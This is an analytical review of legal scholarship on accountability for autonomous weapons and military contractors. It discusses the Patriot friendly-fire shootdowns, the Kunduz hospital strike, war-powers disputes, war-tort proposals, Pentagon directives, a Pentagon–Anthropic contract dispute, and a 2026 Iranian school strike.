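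Proportionality depends on the harm that the attacker could expect beforehand, which complicates the example. If the officer who launched the Harpy knew that the radar stood among apartment blocks, a prosecutor could argue recklessness, and it would hardly matter that the weapon made the final dive by itself. If nobody could have known, the strike may have been an accident rather than a violation. The hardest situation for the law is one in which an analyst knows about the apartment blocks but the information never reaches the officer. Members of the organisation then have enough knowledge between them to make one person guilty, but no individual has all of it.

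### Whether the combination is worse than its parts

Dickinson writes that the combined problem is "very likely" worse than the sum of its parts, and the example of the analyst and the officer is the best reason to believe her. When contractors use ordinary weapons, somebody pulls the trigger, and a jury eventually convicted four of the Nisour Square guards. When soldiers use an autonomous weapon without contractors, perhaps nobody pulls a trigger, but everyone involved belongs to one chain of command, and superiors can demand to know who knew what. When contractors and an autonomous weapon are both involved, there may be no shooter, and the analyst who had the crucial fact works for a company outside the chain of command.

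Dickinson argues from the structure of the law and offers no actual case. Her Harpy example involves no particular contractor. Her evidence that contractors influence targeting comes from remotely piloted drones, while her evidence on automatic defences mostly concerns testing, upkeep and technical support. A mechanic who services a C-RAM battery complicates blame no more than one who services an ordinary missile. Outsourcing could even help an investigator a little, since a well-written contract records who had which task. The claim is plausible for criminal trials, but Dickinson goes too far in adding that the problem grows "exponentially" once contractors feed information to an autonomous system.

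### War without American casualties

Dickinson also argues that drones and contractors have shifted the decision to go to war from Congress toward the president. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and control spending, and makes the president commander-in-chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to halt "hostilities" after sixty days unless Congress has approved them. Drones and contractors keep American soldiers out of danger, which makes war politically easier, and the official casualty count excludes contractors. Government lawyers could then cite the low risk to troops as a reason Congress need not approve the fighting.

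In the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without a combat casualty of its own, while Yugoslav civilian casualties were about 480 to 530. A resolution to authorise the air strikes failed in the House of Representatives on a 213–213 tie, but Congress funded the campaign. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argued at the time that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it, although the War Powers Resolution purports to rule out this kind of inference. The office did not present Kosovo as an operation that had avoided the risks of ground troops until 2011, when it was defending the use of force in Libya.

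In March 2011 President Barack Obama joined an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that this was not a war in the constitutional sense, which would typically require prolonged fighting that exposed US personnel to significant risk. Over the office's objections, other administration lawyers argued that the campaign did not even count as "hostilities", largely because piloted aircraft had soon moved into a supporting role. Drones kept striking until the day Gaddafi died and, by Dickinson's figures, carried out 145 strikes, almost half the American total. The House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign, but it also refused to order a withdrawal.

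The campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, fits the pattern less well. The Obama administration relied on laws Congress had passed years earlier to authorise force against al-Qaeda and in Iraq, and did not need to base its case on low casualties. Dickinson worried that later lawyers could apply the Libya reasoning to a campaign of that kind, though she thought Obama's lawyers would probably not have gone so far.

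Very little of this depends on autonomy. Over Kosovo, drones only gathered information, and piloted aircraft did the bombing. Over Libya, people flew the armed Predators by remote control. The legal argument didn't rest entirely on remote control either. The Office of Legal Counsel dated its Libya opinion 1 April 2011, about three weeks before the Pentagon announced that it would use armed Predators there, and based the opinion on a limited air campaign without ground troops. Only the narrower claim about "hostilities" depended heavily on drones. Dickinson also writes that drones played an even larger part against Islamic State than in Libya, but she puts their share of strikes at about 15 per cent.

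Autonomy could still matter later by reducing the number of people needed to operate drones. A crew far from the battlefield would be no safer if the aircraft chose its own targets, but the need for a crew limits how many drones can fly. In 2015 the Air Force had to cut drone flights because its operators were exhausted.

The importance of contractors varied from war to war. In the Balkans they outnumbered US troops by about three to two, which let the United States send only 7,000 soldiers to keep the peace in Kosovo. In July 2015 the Defense Department employed 41,900 contractors in the region that included Iraq and Syria. In Libya their role was smaller and came mostly after the air campaign, so it does little to explain the legal opinions of 2011.

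### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Dickinson studied contracts in which the government was supposed to limit what the company did, but in a dispute that began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic tried to use contract terms to limit the government. It supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated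 the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. The California court struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority finding the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. A win for Anthropic might not restore the limits in practice, because the Pentagon had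 expected to move all its classified AI work to other systems by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

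## Investigation and discipline when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm

A government can respond to an unlawful attack without putting anyone on trial. It can have an officer investigate, reprimand or demote people, and change its training or equipment. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Dickinson calls this administrative accountability and argues that the debate over autonomous weapons has largely overlooked it. Unlike most war crimes trials, an internal inquiry doesn't require proof of intent or recklessness. It can find that a crew trusted a bad radar reading and nobody committed a crime, but that the software still has to change.

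Dickinson wants such inquiries to supplement prosecutions and lawsuits, which she thinks are sometimes more appropriate. Her case is partly practical, because governments already use these procedures and after some accidents nothing else will be available.

### Mashaw's six questions

People who demand "accountability" often don't explain what they want. Dickinson uses six questions that Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of US administrative law, asks about any form of accountability. In her chapter, she directly answers five of them for both criminal and administrative accountability, and the answers to the sixth, "for what", follow from her argument.

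| Mashaw's question | Criminal liability | Administrative accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer? | Usually one person, occasionally an organisation | A person, or an organisation inside the government or working with it |
| To whom? | The state and its people | Often the public, sometimes the victims |
| For what? | A crime | Any suspected violation of the law of armed conflict, and the failures behind it |
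| Through what process? | A trial with strict procedures | Anything from a formal hearing to an officer's inquiry or a committee's report |
| By what standard? | Usually proof of intent | Flexible, so a careless act or a bad procedure can be enough |
| With what effect? | Prison, sometimes a fine | Penalties such as demotion, dismissal or loss of pay, or reform of the organisation |

An autonomous weapon fits badly into the first row because it can cause the harm but can't be held responsible for it. Administrative accountability works better here because an inquiry can examine a whole organisation without finding one guilty person. The second row is less convincing because, in an ordinary Army inquiry, the investigator reports to the commander who appointed him, and the military decides what to release to the public.

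### Civil claims and "war torts"

A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can claim damages, and carelessness is often enough to prove one. Crootof preferred civil liability to making negligence a crime. *War Torts* (2016), her article, proposed that the state be the liable party, since it can pay compensation and correct the fault.

Dickinson doubted that this added much. States are already responsible for their violations of the law of armed conflict, including violations that aren't crimes. She also saw few places to bring a claim. The International Court of Justice has limited jurisdiction and hears only cases between states, which are often reluctant to sue each other. In national courts, judges may refuse to enforce international law, or the government and its contractors may have immunity.

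Crootof has since expanded the proposal. In a second article with the same main title, *War Torts* (2022), she argues that states should pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. This meets Dickinson's first objection, because existing law gives no claim to a bystander maimed by a lawful strike. The change would also make it less important whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

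In *The Case for War Torts* (2022), an essay prompted by Russia's war in Ukraine, Crootof addresses the shortage of courts by proposing a new, permanent international body to compensate individual civilians. It could work like a court, a claims commission, or the fund for victims of the September 2001 attacks, with a choice between a quick payment and a lawsuit. States would have to agree to create and finance it, and those that fight most often would expect to pay the most.

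Dickinson says less about immunity. She suggests in her essay that the new institution could require states to set up their own claims procedures, but she doesn't say which legal protections they would have to give up. Crootof (2023) discusses the design in more detail in *Implementing War Torts*, including standards of liability and possible defences. The need remains. Hathaway and Squires (2026) write in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that civilians often get no compensation even when a state has acted unlawfully.

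Crootof and Dickinson differ most on what makes a military learn. Crootof thinks that without legal liability for accidents, states have little incentive to study them. Dickinson expects more from officials, arguing that investigating violations can create a group of experts inside government who come to believe in the rules, much as she had found with military lawyers. The record of the Patriot, an Army air defence system, gives some support to both views.

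### The Patriot accidents

The Patriot missile system has two modes for engaging a target. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot's computer mistook the descending jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although only Iraq's mattered. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a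 second identification system, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the machine.

The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot destroyed on 2 April, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two different accounts of how this happened. According to the official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch.

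John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the Army's work on crew vigilance after the accidents, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that radar interference had produced a false missile track. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile where the track had been and homed in on White's jet.

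An inquiry that accepted the official summary would recommend retraining people to recognise aircraft, while one that accepted Hawley's account would also recommend changing the link between "ready" and "fire". In his version, the system engaged a target that no human had meant to attack, which fits the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon quite well.

Dickinson's account of the Patriot investigations mixes in a separate accident. She writes that Brigadier General David Edgington found that a fighter pilot had rushed the decision to bomb, but that nobody had been criminal, negligent or reckless. Neither Patriot shootdown involved a pilot bombing anything, and her source is a *New York Times* article about an Air Force F-15E that bombed an American artillery unit on 3 April 2003. *Friendly Fire* (2005), a blog post by a former officer that quotes the newspaper at length,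 puts the toll at three soldiers dead and five wounded. The F-15E's crew mistook the unit for an Iraqi missile battery, largely because they wrongly believed that an Iraqi missile had shot down a Navy plane in the area that night. That plane was almost certainly White's, which a Patriot had shot down, so the Patriot's error probably helped cause the bombing.

Her main point holds despite the mix-up. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, didn't want any. Hawley adds that an Army board did recommend reprimanding the tactical director for failing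 to stop the missile in flight. He thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

When there is nobody to punish, the case for administrative accountability depends on the reforms it can produce. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, set up a task force on the Patriot missile system that worked from August 2003 to June 2004 (Defense Science Board, 2005). Dickinson's chapter mistakenly says the work began in 2005. The task force found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that crews in Iraq faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 allied flights. It recommended giving operators more control and fixing the identification system, which had already failed in many training exercises.

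Dickinson writes that this report led to significant reforms. Hawley is less satisfied. He had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The military had this knowledge but acted on it only after the accidents had killed three men. The Army then added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer, but by 2017 it had not made their training much longer.

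### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. By Dickinson's count the attack killed 42 people: 24 patients, 14 staff and four caretakers. Hospital staff alerted the US military while the attack was under way, but the firing didn't stop immediately.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed General William Hickman to investigate under Army Regulation 15-6, which governs the Army's administrative inquiries. As Dickinson summarises the report, the crew meant to hit a nearby site that insurgents controlled. The aircraft had left early, before receiving the list of places it must not strike. Its video feed failed, so senior commanders couldn't see what the crew saw, and enemy fire disrupted the alignment of its targeting system. Troops on the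 ground confirmed the target although they couldn't see it. Senior officials had both the list and the hospital's coordinates but didn't notice that the coordinates were on the list.

The investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict but that nobody had committed a war crime, so the case did not go to military prosecutors. Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties that included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training before deployment, and command systems. Dickinson complains that *The New York Times* reported the lack of criminal charges and left out Carter's order. She is right that reforms can matter more than punishment, though ordering a review doesn't guarantee improvement.

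Neither case is an exact example of the unlawful harm by an autonomous weapon that Dickinson's argument concerns. The Patriot accidents involved automation, but shooting down an allied aircraft by mistake does not normally violate the law of armed conflict. The Kunduz strike involved violations, but people chose the target and fired. Still, the two cases show that the same procedures can examine both kinds of error, and an autonomous weapon's strike on a hospital would probably involve both.

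### The legal duty and the penalties

The Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute grave breaches, the worst violations, and to take the measures needed to suppress all other acts contrary to the Conventions. Dickinson reads this second duty, together with the general duty to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, as requiring some form of administrative accountability. The official Red Cross commentary supports her reading, since it mentions administrative and disciplinary measures. Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, including those that are not war crimes. The United States never joined the protocol, though many of its rules arguably bind all states as custom.

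This reading is reasonable, but under it states would have to do little. Dickinson concedes that the treaties leave the form of accountability open, so a state could argue that a quiet reprimand is enough. US policy when she wrote was more specific, requiring the military to report and thoroughly investigate any possible violation backed by credible information, and to take corrective action where appropriate.

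Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which Crootof quotes, "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions, even when civilians die. If an unforeseen malfunction is not a violation either, the policy might not require an investigation.

American commanders have a wide choice of penalties. They can counsel or reprimand service members, order extra instruction or withdraw privileges. They can also give them a poor performance report, reassign or discharge them, bar them from re-enlisting, or require them to pay for the damage. Non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a court-martial, goes as far as reduction in rank, loss of pay and short periods of confinement.

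Dickinson's definition covers organisations that work with the government, but nearly all the penalties she lists are designed for members of the armed forces. A commander can't demote an engineer at Northrop Grumman, for example. To penalise a contractor, the government would have to rely on the terms of the contract.

She proposes a dedicated Defense Department directive explaining which accidents with autonomous weapons fall under the law of armed conflict, when individuals should face penalties, and through which procedure. The armed services would make their separate rules consistent, and the department would clarify when civilians rather than officers should study an accident. She also calls for more openness and independence. She suggests that governments could discuss how to improve inquiries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where supporters and opponents of a ban had reached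 deadlock.

### The military investigating itself

Campbell commanded the force that carried out the Kunduz attack, chose the investigator, and then approved most of the report. Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticised the closed process in 2016. He wanted a court of inquiry, an existing but more formal procedure that could have heard much of the evidence in public and closed its sessions to discuss secrets. Australia's similar boards and commissions of inquiry can compel some civilian witnesses to testify, and their proceedings are generally public.

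Fidell also wanted someone outside the chain of command to decide whether to hold a court-martial. Dickinson treats his criticism as a plan for improving administrative accountability, but this part concerns criminal justice. It also points to a danger she doesn't fully address, which is that an internal inquiry can end a criminal case before a prosecutor sees it. The reported reason for bringing no charges over Kunduz was that the attack was unintentional, but a reckless attack can also be a war crime. An independent prosecutor should have assessed whether the people who approved the strike were reckless. Congress met part of Fidell's demand in 2021 by passing a law under which specialist military prosecutors, rather than commanders, decide whether to bring charges of murder and certain other serious crimes.

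Other lawyers disagree about how much separation international law requires. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, thinks an investigation inside the chain of command can be independent if nobody wrongly interferes with it. A UN committee of experts took a stricter view in its 2010 report on Israeli and Palestinian investigations.

Dickinson concedes to critics that officials have wide discretion over whether to start an inquiry and what penalty to impose, that their independence is sometimes questionable, and that secrecy and a confusing number of procedures weaken the results. Outsiders don't necessarily solve the problem. She notes that most members of the Patriot task force were not military, but the Defense Science Board's list includes employees of defence companies such as General Dynamics and SAIC, and its full report is classified.

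### Directive 3000.09 and the arrival of autonomous weapons

Dickinson wrote, inaccurately, that the Defense Department had placed a "temporary ban" on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, made such weapons difficult to approve but prohibited no type of weapon outright. It required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary could waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt from this review, as were supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack.

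The department reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version keeps the standard of human judgment and the two-stage review, and adds a working group and a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. Both versions mainly cover design, testing, approval and use, so neither is the accountability directive Dickinson wanted.

Her view that full autonomy might be decades away is also out of date. It was doubtful even in 2018, given what the Harpy could do and how the Patriot worked in automatic mode. Tarullo's *Shock & Awe* (2024) reports that the department announced plans in 2023 to deploy autonomous weapons by 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that by March 2026 advances in AI had helped such weapons spread among the major powers, and that China and Russia were investing heavily in drone swarms.

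Dickinson's later volume *Big Data and Armed Conflict* (Oxford University Press) covers legal questions about data in war and in hostile acts short of war. These questions matter for accountability because a person or machine can follow every rule and still hit the wrong building if the record of that building is out of date.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relies on a Bloomberg investigation.

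The US military opened an inquiry into the strike on a school in Iran in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, while the review was still unreleased, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

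AI's part in the strike has therefore been reported but not officially established. Erfan's headline overstates it, since the officials named AI as one of several causes. They said the military used AI for targeting work that had previously taken human analysts hours. A Tomahawk flies to a target someone has already selected, so nothing in this account suggests the missile selected the school.

The staffing cuts are also relevant to Dickinson's proposal. In 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. In 2023, the department issued common rules for assessing and investigating such harm, a step towards the uniform system Dickinson wanted. Hegseth later abolished teams that did this work. Erfan describes the department's civilian-protection office as "gutted" by the time of the strike.

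PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster, but it attributes this claim to officials in the Pentagon's inquiry. If the claim is true, doubt about who fired the missiles does little to explain the long wait for the findings.
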